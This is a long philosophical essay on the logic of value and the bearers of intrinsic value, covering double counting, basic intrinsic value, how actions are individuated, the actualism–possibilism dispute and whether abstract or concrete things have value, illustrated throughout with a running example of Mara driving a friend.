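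Von Wright, a Finnish philosopher, noticed that when someone prefers one state of affairs to another and both could obtain, it is unclear what she is comparing. Suppose Mara's friend prefers getting a lift to getting a card, but might get both. Von Wright took him to prefer getting only the lift to getting only the card. On this account, preferring *p* to *q* means preferring *p* without *q* to *q* without *p*, with everything else the same. Von Wright also suggested that a state of affairs is good if it is better than its negation.

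Chisholm and Sosa thought this made too many things good. Nobody's being in pain is better than its negation, somebody's being in pain, but it would also obtain in an empty universe, and an empty universe doesn't seem to contain anything good. In place of von Wright's suggestion they gave four definitions:

- A state of affairs is indifferent if it is not better than its negation and its negation is not better than it.
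- It is neutral if it has the same value as some indifferent state of affairs.
- It is good if it is better than some indifferent state of affairs.
- It is bad if some indifferent state of affairs is better than it.

There being stones is indifferent, because it is neither better nor worse than there being no stones. Someone's being pleased is better than there being stones, so it is good. Someone's being in pain is worse, so it is bad. Nobody's being in pain is neutral, because it is no better than there being stones. But it isn't indifferent, because it is better than its negation, someone's being in pain. So the negation of something bad need not be good, contrary to both Meinong and Jeffrey.

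These definitions also supply the zero that Savage's scale lacks, using only "better" and negation. Savage could not have defined zero this way, because his outcomes, such as a six-egg omelette, have no negation. But the method works only if all indifferent states of affairs are equal in value, which Chisholm and Sosa took as an axiom. They also said that two states of affairs have the same value if neither is better than the other. Like Savage's assumption about order, this rules out a choice in which neither option is better but the two are not equal.

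### How 60 becomes 180

In a logic of this kind, any two states of affairs combine to form a third, their conjunction, so adding up values can count the same good more than once. Suppose Tuesday contains three independent goods: the friend's relief (worth 10), something the doctor learns (worth 20), and Mara's loyalty (worth 30). The day should then be worth 60. But it also contains the conjunction of each pair of goods, and these are worth 30, 40 and 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same numbers to show that counting these conjunctions too brings the total to 180.

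Dividing by three doesn't always correct the error, because its size depends on how many facts we include, even if they have no value. Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, gives the example of a whole with three parts, A, B and C, where only A has any value, and it is worth 10. A-and-B and A-and-C are also worth 10 each, so adding up all the smaller parts gives 30. If we add a fourth part, such as the fact that it rained, A appears in seven of the smaller parts and the total rises to 70. If we calculated value this way, a longer description of the same pleasure would make the day better.

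Double counting can also happen without combining separate goods. In another of Perrine's examples, George sits down after work and enjoys a beer. Three states of affairs obtain:

- George experiences some pleasure.
- George experiences some pleasure in his beer.
- George experiences a great deal of pleasure in his beer.

These three states of affairs are different, since the first could obtain without the second and the second without the third, but there is only one pleasure. The same problem affects instrumental value. All three are effects of George's drinking the beer, so if we add up the value of everything good that it causes, we count his pleasure three times.

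This problem arises for actions as much as for pleasures. Mara keeps a promise to drive her friend, and she keeps it out of loyalty. If we give 10 to her keeping the promise and 15 to her keeping it out of loyalty, we should not conclude that the drive contributed 25. Anyone who applies V to propositions about actions has to say which of the many true propositions about an action to count.

### Basic intrinsic value

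In 1967 the American philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed counting only the states of affairs that have "basic" intrinsic value. If relief, learning and loyalty each have basic value, their combinations also have value, but it is not basic because it comes from the values of the parts. Harman did not say exactly which values are basic, and he admitted that he could not show that all other intrinsic value is a sum of them.

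The idea of basic value is also useful to hedonists. A pleasant evening with friends includes wine and a card game as well as pleasure. Perrine points out that if only states of affairs purely about pleasure can have value, then no evening, life or possible world has any. Hedonists can avoid this by saying that only pleasure has *basic* value. The evening can then be good for its own sake because of the pleasures it contains. This value isn't instrumental, because the pleasures are parts of the evening, not effects of it.

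In 1974, Warren Quinn suggested that the basic propositions place a particular sentient individual at a specific point on some scale, such as happiness, virtue or wisdom. They are also logically simple, meaning they do not contain "and", "or" or "not". Perrine objects that Quinn doesn't explain which scales are relevant to value, and that his account allows all three propositions about George to be basic. The second objection seems too harsh. "Some pleasure" is not a specific point on a scale, so Quinn can exclude at least the first two propositions, though he would probably also want a more exact figure than "a great deal".

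Perrine's complaint about logical simplicity is more serious. Ross thought it better for a good person to be happy and a bad person unhappy than the other way around. If virtue is worth 10, vice −10, happiness 5 and unhappiness −5, both arrangements add up to 0. Ross saw this as evidence for Moore's principle of organic unities. One could keep the method of adding by saying that happiness has no basic value by itself, while being virtuous and happy does. But being virtuous and happy is a conjunction, so Quinn's account would not allow it to be basic.

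Fred Feldman allowed this kind of repair. In work published in 2000, he held that a basic state of affairs attributes a core valuable property to something, includes all the essential information and nothing extraneous, and has a definite amount of value that no wider whole can cancel. The value of a possible world is then the sum of its basic values. Brentano, for example, held that pleasure as such is good but condemned malicious pleasure, such as pleasure at someone else's misfortune. On Feldman's approach, one could say that "she is pleased" leaves out essential information, and that the basic state of affairs is her being pleased at his misfortune, which is bad from the start, so no wider whole has to cancel a good.

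This preserves the claim that values add up, but if every apparent organic unity is just a sign that we started with the wrong basic states of affairs, no example could ever refute that claim. Moore and Feldman then disagree about how to account for the value of a complex whole. Moore gives values to simple things and adds an extra amount for the whole, while Feldman gives a value to the whole and denies basic value to its parts.

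Perrine objects that Feldman does not say what the information is essential for. It can't just be essential for identifying the basic states of affairs, since that would be circular. Feldman avoided a strict definition so that hedonists and their opponents could use the same concept.

In 1999, Michael Zimmerman defined a state of affairs as having basic intrinsic value if it has intrinsic value and none of its proper parts does. This explains why the relief together with the rain is not basic, since the relief alone has value. In Perrine's counterexample, Tully acts kindly from a stable character, with an amount of benevolence proportionate to the act. If this state of affairs has basic value, then presumably his acting kindly from a stable character with *some* amount of benevolence is valuable too. But the second state seems to be part of the first, because nobody can think of the first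 without thinking of the second. If it is, the first cannot be basic by Zimmerman's definition.

Zimmerman's revised account of 2001 suggests an answer. It requires anyone who contemplates a state of affairs with basic value to favour it, disfavour it or be indifferent to it to a precisely corresponding degree. "Some benevolence" could mean a little or a lot, so no precise degree of favour corresponds to it, and Zimmerman could deny that it has any intrinsic value. This also suits the function V, which must return a number. But it implies that when we learn only that Tully was kind, or that George enjoyed his beer, we have not learned of anything intrinsically good, which is hard to believe.

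On Perrine's own account, a detail is relevant if adding it changes which favourable or unfavourable attitudes are fitting. That George drank his beer on a Tuesday is irrelevant, because we should be equally pleased for him if he drank it on a Wednesday. That he enjoyed it a great deal is relevant, because we should then be more pleased for him. A "core" property contains all and only the relevant information. A state of affairs has basic value if it has value for its own sake, attributes a core property to something, and has no proper part that does so. Less specific states of affairs, such as Tully's having some benevolence, can be valuable without being basic, so Perrine avoids his own objection to Zimmerman.

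Perrine intends the account to be neutral between theories of value, so it does not settle the disputes about action. Everyone can agree that the colour of Mara's car is irrelevant, but Kant and Mill would disagree about her motive. They would therefore choose different basic states of affairs, and Perrine's definition is compatible with either choice. Under it, we count each good once, but we need a theory of value to know what to count.

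### "Or" and "not"

Suppose that John's being pleased has a basic value of 10 and Jane's being displeased has a basic value of −20. The conjunction is worth −10. The value of the disjunction, that John is pleased or Jane is displeased, is much less clear. It could obtain because of his pleasure, her displeasure or both, so there is some case for each of 10, −20 and −10.

Jeffrey's rule would assign the disjunction a value, but only given probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that only John's pleasure obtains, a 10% chance that only Jane's displeasure does, and a 10% chance of both. The disjunction is then worth (4 − 2 − 1) / 0.6, or about 1.7. If we swap the first two probabilities, it is worth about −13.3. This is reasonable for a measure of how welcome the news would be. But if intrinsic value depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, as Moore held, it shouldn't change from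 good to bad because Jane has become more likely to be unhappy.

Negations raise a similar problem. If John is not pleased, he may be in agony, asleep or dead. Chisholm, Quinn and others tried to calculate the values of disjunctions and negations from the values of simpler states of affairs by rules other than addition. Zimmerman argued that disjunctive and negative states of affairs have no intrinsic value, so that addition is enough for the states that do. His view has some appeal, because the disjunctions that are true whenever John is pleased do not seem to be further goods. If he is pleased, it is also true that he is pleased or there are stones, that he is pleased or it is raining, and so on without end.

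Zimmerman's answer is harder to apply to omissions. A broken promise seems bad, and Mara breaks hers by not driving. If negative states of affairs have no value, her not driving has none, and her having promised may have none either. The badness must then belong to the conjunction, that she promised to drive and did not. That conjunction could still have basic value, since neither of its parts has any. But then "she did not drive" contributes to something bad without being bad itself, so we cannot find what was bad about the omission by looking at it alone.

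### What fills the variable

These systems settle in advance what kind of thing can have value. In Chisholm and Sosa's logic, "is better than" has to stand between two sentences, so we can write that Mara's having driven is better than her having worked, but not that the drive itself was better than the shift, although that is good English. If we represent the drive by the proposition that she drove, we may get every comparison right, but this doesn't show that the proposition is what has the value. An atlas can correctly pair the names of mountains with heights, but the mountains have those heights, not the names. Tucker accuses some philosophers of value of confusing models of goods with the goods themselves in this way.

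The difference between Savage and Jeffrey shows that their notation doesn't establish what people choose. Suppose the cook decides to use the saucer. Savage would represent the act as a function from states to consequences, and Jeffrey as the proposition that the cook breaks the egg into the saucer. Both may represent the cook's preferences correctly, but a function is not a proposition, so at most one of them can have identified what the cook chose. Neither representation rules out the ordinary view that the cook chose to do something with an egg, in a kitchen, at a particular time.

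## What kind of thing an evaluated action is, 1957 to today

Mara stops outside her friend's house. She presses down her hand, sounds the horn, signals that she has arrived and, without meaning to, wakes the neighbour. If these are four actions, "the worth of her action" could refer to the worth of any of them. If they are one action, the signalling and the waking are the same thing and should have the same worth, although the friend was glad of the signal and the neighbour was not glad to be woken. Philosophers have disagreed since the late 1950s about how to count actions in such cases, and the correct answer determines what the function V applies to.

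### One action or four

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised the question in *Intention* (1957) with the example of a man who moves his arm, works a pump, fills a cistern with poisoned water and poisons the people in the house it supplies. Anscombe thought these were four descriptions of one action. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another, as when a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. Mara can give her reason for signalling, but if someone asks why she is waking the neighbour, she will say that she didn't know she was.

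Anscombe applied this point to ethics in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), where she objected that Kant's test for maxims is useless until someone says which descriptions of an action are relevant. The same act can be described as a lie or as a lie told in particular circumstances, and a maxim using one description may pass the test while a maxim using the other fails. Likewise, if Mara's single action is good as a signal and bad as a way of treating neighbours, V needs a second input and becomes V(a, d), where d is a description.

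The American philosopher Donald Davidson agreed with Anscombe's count and gave a theory of what is being counted. He held that actions are events, which happen once, at a particular time and place, and have causes and effects. His argument of 1967 starts from adverbs. If Jones buttered some toast in the bathroom at midnight, it follows that he buttered some toast in the bathroom, and that he buttered some toast. Davidson explained this by reading the first sentence as a claim that there is an event with several features:

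∃e (e is a buttering of toast by Jones & e is in the bathroom & e is at midnight)

Here "∃e" means "there is an event e such that". Anyone who accepts the conjunction must also accept what remains when we remove one of its parts. So ordinary reasoning about what people did seems to commit us to the existence of events, and Mara's signalling and her waking the neighbour can be one event with two features.

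Davidson left "slowly" out of this treatment. A swim across the English Channel may be a fast swim but a slow crossing, even though the swim and the crossing are the same event. "Good" often behaves the same way, so a follower of Davidson can say that one event was a good signal and a bad way to treat a neighbour. But we can also ask how good it was overall that the event happened. If the friend's knowing that Mara had arrived was worth 5 and the neighbour's lost sleep −3, and nothing else matters, the answer is 2, and on Davidson's theory "the worth of the action" then refers to that single amount.

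His theory also determines where an action ends. A queen who pours poison into the king's ear has nothing further to do to kill him, even if he dies hours later, so Davidson concluded that the killing and the pouring are the same action. The death is an effect that lets us describe the pouring as a killing. Similarly, when Ross's promiser posts a book to his friend, his action ends when he lets go of the parcel. Ross had counted the book's arrival as part of the act, but Davidson would call it an effect. If Davidson is right, and Moore is right that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, then the act's intrinsic value is fixed once he posts the book, before anyone knows whether he has kept his promise.

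Alvin Goldman counted acts differently in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). He held that a particular act is a person's exemplifying a certain property at a certain time, so two properties mean two acts. In one of his examples, a chess player performs four acts when he moves his hand, moves his queen, checkmates his opponent and gives him a heart attack. Goldman pointed out that the word "by" works in only one direction. Mara wakes the neighbour by sounding the horn, but she doesn't sound the horn by waking the neighbour. If the sounding and the waking were identical, it is hard to see how this relation could hold in only one direction. Davidson's defenders reply that "by" explains how a further description comes to be true of an event, rather than relating two events.

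On Goldman's theory, V can give 5 to the signalling and −3 to the waking without contradiction. But we then can't add up the worth of everything Mara did. Sounding the horn had both effects, so it might be worth 2. Adding the values of all three acts gives 4, which counts the friend's knowledge and the neighbour's tiredness twice each, just as adding up the values of overlapping states of affairs counts one pleasure several times.

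Around 1970 Roderick Chisholm moved further from Davidson by arguing that events are a kind of state of affairs, which exists whether or not it ever obtains and can obtain more than once. He cited the way people talk about recurrence, as when they say that someone takes the same walk every evening. If Mara sounds her horn again on Friday, then on Chisholm's view the same event has happened twice. Davidson replied that this talk need mean only that two similar events have followed one another. The popular definition of ethical value is literally true only if something like Chisholm's view is right, since his is the only one of these theories that makes actions themselves abstract. But if nobody is asleep on Friday, Mara's sounding her horn is still the same state of affairs as before and so has the same worth. To record the difference, we would have to evaluate a narrower state of affairs,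 such as her sounding it while the neighbour is asleep.

The theories apply to the rest of the drive in the same way. Suppose that Mara drives to the hospital, gets her friend there and keeps her promise:

| | What Mara does | What V applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | One action with three descriptions | The action under a description |
| Davidson | One event | The event |
| Goldman | Three acts, each happening once | Each act |
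| Chisholm | Three states of affairs, each able to obtain again | Each state of affairs |

If we count actions as Davidson does, we cannot ask whether keeping the promise was worth more than the drive, because they are the same event. We can give the drive −1 for the petrol and the keeping of the promise 10 if we count as Goldman or Chisholm does. The difference is smaller than it looks, since a follower of Davidson can still say that the event was good *because* it was the keeping of a promise, and Moore and Ross could still dispute whether that feature adds any value.

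### Options that nobody carries out

The best argument that what we evaluate is abstract comes from Mara's choice on Monday night between driving and working. She concludes that driving would be better, so she won't work the shift, and an option that nobody takes has no token. If only tokens had worth, V would have nothing to apply to on that side of her comparison. Yet the comparison makes sense and may well be correct. So she seems to be comparing things that exist whether or not she acts on them, such as types of action or states of affairs. Ralph Wedgwood argues similarly about outcomes that do not obtain.

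A defender of events can reply that Mara is thinking about what *would* have worth. An architect may judge one design warmer than another, although designs are not warm and she will build only one of the houses. She means that a house built to the first design would be warmer than a house built to the second. Likewise, driving might be the better option because a drive, if it happened, would be better than a shift, if that happened instead. I think this account of where the worth would be is hard to reject, but the function Mara uses on Monday still takes plans as its inputs, whatever has the value on Tuesday.

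A plan leaves out details that can affect an action's value. Mara could drive her friend to hospital in several ways. We can suppose that driving sober by the main road is worth 10, taking the scenic route and arriving late is worth 4, and driving drunk is worth −20. V(driving) could then be the value of the best version, the value of the version she would in fact carry out, or an average weighted by probability, as in Jeffrey's theory. An actual drive does not raise this problem, because its route and the driver's condition are fixed, but on Monday there is no actual drive to evaluate.

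Which options we compare also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces this question to a 1968 argument by Hector-Neri Castañeda. Suppose the best thing a teacher can do on a warm, noisy morning is open the window and shut the door. If he ought to do both, then presumably he ought to do each. But a utilitarian says a person ought to do something only if it produces more good than anything else he could do. Opening the window would then have to produce more good than shutting the door, and vice versa. Lars Bergström replied that these are not alternatives, because the teacher can do both, and that a moral theory should compare only options that exclude one another. That removes the contradiction in this case but leaves open how to evaluate an act when its worth depends on what the person does next.

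### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up that problem in 1986 with a case that they adapted from Holly Smith. As Chung (2019), in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, tells it, Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best thing he can do is to accept and then write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and nobody would ever review the book, which is the worst result. Declining comes in between, because someone less suitable can then take the job. Let us give the three courses numbers:

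| Course | Worth |
|---|---|
| Accept and write the review | 10 |
| Decline | 6 |
| Accept and never write it | 0 |

Nothing prevents Procrastinate from writing. He would have the time and the books, and he would freely do other things instead.

Actualists say that he ought to decline. They judge an act by what would actually happen if the person did it. If he accepted, he would never write the review, so accepting is worth 0, while declining is worth 6. Possibilists say that he ought to accept. They hold that he ought to do whatever belongs to the best course he could follow over time. That course is worth 10 and includes accepting.

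The actualist's reason is clearer when the stakes are higher. Suppose that an unwritten review would cost a young author her career. Possibilism still implies that Procrastinate ought to accept, although he would ruin her if he did. A friend who knows his habits would surely tell him to decline. Possibilists reply that the best advice can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fred Feldman's example of a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. Possibilists add that Procrastinate may have a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write the review, as well as an unconditional obligation to accept and write it.

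Their own complaint is that actualism lets people escape duties by being unreliable. A more conscientious professor with the same invitation would have to accept, and Procrastinate is free to refuse only because he is lazy. In a more extreme case, a murderer could easily refrain from killing both today and tomorrow. But if he killed nobody today, he would kill ten people tomorrow, and if he killed one person today, he would kill nobody tomorrow. Simple actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

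Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they agreed with part of the possibilist's verdict. Accepting and then writing is worth more than declining, so Procrastinate ought to accept and write. He also ought to decline, and he cannot do both. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply, which is that he can still do everything he ought. He ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that would no longer be true, and he would have no duty to decline. They had to give up the principle behind Castañeda's argument, that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

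They could say this because, according to a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separated the question of how to evaluate an option from the question of which set of options to consider. From the pair "accept" and "decline", Procrastinate ought to decline. From the three complete courses in the table, he ought to accept and write. The answer therefore depends heavily on how we group the options. Suppose a man can go to work (10), gamble at home (2) or kill someone at home (−100), and that if he did not gamble he would kill. From the pair "gamble" and "don't gamble", he ought to gamble, because "don't gamble" includes both going to work and killing, and killing is what he would do. Jackson and Pargetter can correctly reply that from the full set of three he ought to go to work, but someone who wants to know what to do still needs to know which set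 to use.

A further case of Smith's suggests where to look. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. She can change lanes or not, and accelerate or not, with these results (the numbers are mine only in the sense that they illustrate her ranking):

| | Accelerates | Doesn't accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes lanes | 5 | 2 |
| Stays in lane | −50 | 10 |

In fact, Jones is going to change lanes without accelerating. Since she won't accelerate, staying in her lane (10) is better than changing lanes (2). Since she will change lanes, accelerating (5) is better than not accelerating (2). But if she follows both verdicts, she stays in her lane, accelerates and hits the truck. Each verdict treats the other half of her conduct as fixed, although she controls both halves at once.

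This led some philosophers to a middle position called securitism. On this view, a fact about what a person would do counts as fixed only if the person lacks a certain kind of control over it now. Jones can stay in lane without accelerating just by deciding to, so she ought to do that. Procrastinate ought to accept if some resolution he could make today would get the review written, and decline if he would put it off whatever he resolved today. This seems the most sensible of the three views, though it still excuses people whose bad habits are strong enough to defeat their resolutions.

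All can agree that the three complete courses are worth 10, 6 and 0. They disagree about "accept", which is part of two of them and has no number until someone decides how to complete it. We could avoid the problem by applying V only to complete courses of action, which the American philosopher Douglas Portmore calls "maximal sets of actions" in his *Glossary*. These can still be abstract, as the popular definition requires, but nobody could list them all. Ordinary actions such as keeping a promise or accepting an invitation would also have worth only through the courses that contain them.

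### The doing and the deed

Constantine Sandis (2017) thinks that moral philosophers have caused themselves trouble by using "action" for two things. *The Doing and the Deed* distinguishes what a person does from that person's doing of it. Suppose Eevee and Ceddy both give money to a charity for battery hens, Eevee to impress Simon and Ceddy to help the hens. They have done the same thing, and it was the right thing to do, but Eevee's doing it was showing off, while Ceddy's was an attempt to help. Mara and Nils differ in the same way.

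Sandis argues that motives cannot affect whether the deed is right, because people with different motives can do the same deed. But motives do affect how we should judge each person's doing of it. He concludes that consequentialists and virtue ethicists, who explain right action by the character of a good person, are often talking about different things, and that some of their disputes "begin to dissolve" once we see this. He also applies the distinction between the deed and the doing of it to history, holding that keeping slaves was as wrong two centuries ago as it would be now, but that we may sometimes judge people's doing of past wrongs more leniently, given what they were in a position to understand.

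Sandis disagrees with Matthew Hanser, who identifies deeds with act-types and doings with tokens. If someone believes that it is raining, other people can share her belief, but her believing it is not an instance of what she believes. Sandis thinks that doings are related to deeds in a similar way. He also denies that deeds are entities of any kind, which would mean that the popular definition is wrong to call them objects. His position is hard to determine, since he also says that there are both type and token things done. The moral argument depends only on the weaker claim that two people can do the same thing.

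Sandis's distinction between the deed and the doing removes some apparent conflicts. Mill says the paid rescuer does what is right, while Kant denies that such acts have moral worth. These views are compatible if Mill is judging the deed and Kant the doing. But Mill and Kant both drew distinctions much like Sandis's, as Ross did later, so neither was confused about this.

Jonathan Dancy doubts that we need two objects of evaluation. He thinks that "she did the right thing for the wrong reason" means that she acted rightly, but for the wrong reasons. Sandis answers that such a person isn't acting rightly, because she does the right thing only by chance. Their disagreement seems to depend on what "rightly" means. Sandis himself says that Ceddy acts "rightly (or at least well)", and Dancy could agree that Eevee does not act well while insisting that she acts rightly.

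A more serious difficulty is that a motive can help determine which deed someone has done. Sandis says that Eevee did one right thing, giving to charity, and one wrong thing, showing off. Showing off is a deed, since Ceddy could do it too, but nobody can show off without wanting to impress. The rightness of some deeds therefore depends on the agent's psychology. Discrimination is a more important example. Suppose an employer may choose either of two equally good applicants, and rejects one because of his race. T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that an agent's reasons do not usually affect whether an act is permissible, treats such cases as an exception. We can say that the employer's deed was discriminating and not just rejecting an application, but then we have made the motive part of the deed, and a virtue ethicist can ask why we should not do the same for Nils.

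In other disagreements, both sides are already judging deeds. Ross and Moore both leave motives aside in Ross's case of 1,000 units of good against 1,001. They disagree about which deed is right, and distinguishing the deed from the doing does not narrow that disagreement.

### What, why and how

In *Of Moral Conduct*, Audi (2023) adds a third element, holding that conduct depends on how we act as well as on what we do and why. Suppose Mara drives her friend as promised, out of loyalty, but sighs at every red light and answers him in single words. Her deed is right and her motive is good, but the way she treats him is wrong. In *Acting rightly* (2021), Audi argues that acting rightly is more than doing the right thing, because people can intend to act in a certain manner, and do so for a reason, and that manner can itself be right or wrong.

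The function from earlier, V(t, r), would then need a third input for manner, becoming V(t, r, m). One might try to avoid the third input by treating "driving him grudgingly" as a narrower type of action. Audi thinks manners apparently do not reduce to kinds of action in this way, but Mara's use of the horn gives some reason to think they do. If she gives two cheerful toots, she greets her friend warmly and wakes the neighbour inconsiderately. Davidson would count this as one event, but it is warm as a greeting and inconsiderate as a waking. Each manner belongs to the event only in relation to one of its types, so it seems simpler to say that the event is both a warm greeting and an inconsiderate waking. These narrower types would then already include the manner, so the function would not need a third input.

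Whichever notation we use, we still have to work out how much each of the three elements matters. Mara's sighing probably makes her drive less admirable without making it a breach of duty. A parent who feeds and clothes a child efficiently but coldly may be failing in a duty, and an insulting manner can make fair criticism morally wrong. Two philosophers could accept Audi's division and still disagree about all three cases, which is perhaps why he goes on to offer separate theories of obligation and value.

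None of this affects the case of Professor Procrastinate. Actualists and possibilists can agree that he would accept from a sincere wish to be useful and would write a gracious reply. They disagree about whether the worth of the deed of accepting depends on what he could do next or on what he would do next.

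## The dispute over abstract and concrete bearers of value, 1956 to today

Actualists and possibilists give Professor Procrastinate opposite advice, but they agree that one course of action can be better than another. They mean that things would go better overall, not that the course would be better for him or a better example of its kind. The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1956 that "good" has no such meaning. If he was right, nothing has this kind of goodness, so there is no point in asking whether it belongs to Mara's drive, to the fact that she drove or to some abstract object.

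### Yellow birds and good singers

Geach's argument relies on a test of whether an adjective can be separated from its noun. "This is a yellow bird" splits into "this is a bird" and "this is yellow", and since birds are animals, it follows that this is a yellow animal. But a big flea is an animal and not a big animal, so we can't separate "big" from "flea". Geach put "good" with "big", because a good singer is a person but may not be a good person. He thought that when "good" appears without a noun, the listener has to supply one. According to his *Good and Evil* (1956), "Seggie is good" means that Seggie is a good man, unless the context shows that the speaker has something like deer-stalking in mind.

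Moore had compared "good" with "yellow" and said that both words stand for simple properties, though only yellow is a natural one. Geach thought Moore had overlooked how the two words differ logically. Some philosophers accepted Geach's account of most uses of "good" but claimed that remarks like "pleasure is good" use the word in a special way. Geach denied this. Danielsson, who rejects several objections to Geach, takes his thesis to be that every meaningful use of "good" either has the form "is a good A" or can be restated in that form.

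Judith Thomson defended a looser version in 1997. She allowed that things can be good in ways that don't involve a kind, but denied that anything is "just plain good". Her denial threatens consequentialism, the view that people should bring about the best outcome, because that view seems to require that some outcomes be just plain better than others.

Geach's test shows that "good" often depends on a noun, but not that it always does. "Old friend" does not split into "old" and "friend", since an old friend may be only twenty, yet "old" can still mean aged. "Good" might likewise have two senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahrad Almotahari and Adam Hosein objected in 2015 that if "good" had a sense that could stand alone, we should be able to use it that way in phrases like "a good singer", and the linguistic evidence suggests we can't. Poppy Mankowitz replied in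 2024 that the evidence favours Moore. She argues that "good" has a moral sense, distinct from its non-moral one, that is not relative to any kind, standard or purpose.

Michael Zimmerman accepts Thomson's premise that whatever is good is good in some way, but replies that intrinsic value is one of those ways, a particular kind of moral value. He uses "moral" broadly. Relief isn't virtuous, but it has this kind of value if morality requires us to favour it. This seems a good reply, because Thomson objects only to goodness of no particular kind.

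Geach can say that Mara's drive was a good drive, because it was smooth and quick, or that it was a good human act. He has more trouble with "it was good that Mara drove", which is ordinary English but has no noun for "good" to modify. We could supply one and call her driving "a good state of affairs", but a state of affairs, unlike a can opener, has no known purpose to judge it by.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

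Philosophers traditionally contrasted intrinsic value with instrumental value. In 1983 Christine Korsgaard argued that this runs two questions together. One is whether we value a thing for its own sake or as a means. The other is whether its value depends on its intrinsic properties or on its relations to other things. The answers give four combinations:

| | Final value | Instrumental value |
|---|---|---|
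| **Intrinsic** | The friend's relief | No clear case, though a sharp knife comes close |
| **Extrinsic** | A beautifully enamelled frying pan | The petrol in Mara's car |

A knife's sharpness is an intrinsic property, but the knife is useful only if there is something to cut, so its instrumental value depends on a relation. Korsgaard, who introduced the frying pan example, thought people choose handsome pans, like mink coats and fine china, partly for their own sakes, but only given the part these things play in their lives. The pan's final value therefore depends on its usefulness, although a plain pan would cook just as well.

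In Shelly Kagan's example, the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake because of its history, even if an identical pen from the same workshop is not. In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add Princess Diana's dress and Napoleon's hat, and borrow John O'Neill's example of a wilderness untouched by humans.

They also find a mistake in Korsgaard's suggestion that a thing's final value is extrinsic if that value comes from people's desires. What gives a thing value may differ from the features for which it is valuable. A chess move is legal because of the position on the board, although human conventions make such positions matter. In the same way, our desires might confer value on a thing that we desire purely for its intrinsic properties. The pen example avoids this problem because we value the pen for its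 history.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider the objection that Diana's dress is only a means of feeling connected to her. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain why people came to value the dress without being what they now value it for. The wilderness is a better example, since it could keep its value even if nobody could visit it. Zimmerman asks why a stamp's rarity should give it final value when its usefulness for sending letters, which is also a relational property, does not. His question is fair, but a similar one arises about intrinsic properties, since only some of them make a thing good.

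If Mara's drive has final value because it kept a promise, its value depends on its history, as the pen's does. Moore had to assign any such value to the whole made up of the promise and the drive, but Korsgaard's distinction allows the drive itself to have it.

### Replacing the pen with a fact

Moore's followers can reply that final value belongs to the fact that the pen Lincoln used exists, not to the pen itself. Lincoln's use of the pen is part of this fact, so the fact can have its value intrinsically. W. D. Ross could treat the frying pan in the same way. The fact that it plays a certain role in our lives would be good for its own sake, and the pan would be good only through its relation to that fact.

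Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards. They argue that if it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that the existence of a valuable thing is always good. We may think that nobody should destroy Diana's dress and still not think that its existence makes the world better. It is also hard to identify the fact that is supposed to have the value. It could be that the dress exists, that it continues to exist, or that nobody wilfully destroys it. Ingmar Persson suggested the fact that the dress belonged to Diana, but it would be strange to think it good that she owned that particular dress.

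The difficulty of choosing a fact is not decisive, because different facts might be valuable in different cases. The doubt about existence is more serious, and it depends on how we should respond to value. If the only proper response is to prefer or promote what has value, then facts and states of affairs are the natural bearers, since we promote a dress only by promoting some state of affairs that involves it. But people also cherish dresses, protect forests and admire music. Rabinowicz gives the example that Bartók's fourth quartet is better than his third. This doesn't seem to mean that it is preferable for the fourth to exist, or for someone to play it.

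Tucker, in *From an Axiological Standpoint* (2019), defends the replacement by arguing that only a state of affairs can be an end. One can aim to talk to Lucy or learn from her, but Lucy herself cannot be an aim. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen had already granted this, and said that by "final" they meant only that the explanation of value stops there. Tucker replies that it ought to stop at something that explains its own value. Suppose a friendship between Linus and Sally is good only if it makes them happy. Their happy friendship then contains everything needed to explain its value, which the friendship alone does not. If we counted both the friendship and the happy friendship as good, we would count the same good twice.

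This shows that a full explanation has to mention their happiness, but not that the wider state has the value. A full explanation of why Mara is tired has to mention her drive, but Mara is still the one who is tired. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen can likewise say that the pen has the value and Lincoln's signature explains it.

### Properties, states of affairs, facts, tropes and events

Philosophers who think that only one kind of thing has intrinsic value disagree about which kind. Panayot Butchvarov chose properties. Lemos (1994), in *The bearers of intrinsic value*, notes that everyday remarks such as "pleasure and wisdom are intrinsically good" suggest this view. But the property of being perfectly just is little comfort if nothing has it. Two people being pleased is also better than one being pleased, although the property of being pleased doesn't improve when a second person has it.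 A. C. Ewing concluded that when we call a property good, we mean that it makes other things good.

Some of this disagreement may be verbal. *The instantiation of values* (2013) treats beauty, politeness and love as values, and the faces, gestures and people that have them as their bearers. Ewing could accept that beauty is a value in this sense while denying that beauty itself is a good thing.

Roderick Chisholm and Fred Feldman took the bearers of value to be abstract states of affairs. Ross chose facts because he thought that what is good is always "something properly expressed by a that-clause". Lemos agrees with Ross that a state of affairs must obtain to be good, but he classes facts as abstract objects, while others take them to be concrete parts of the world. Two philosophers can therefore agree that facts are good but disagree about whether anything concrete is good.

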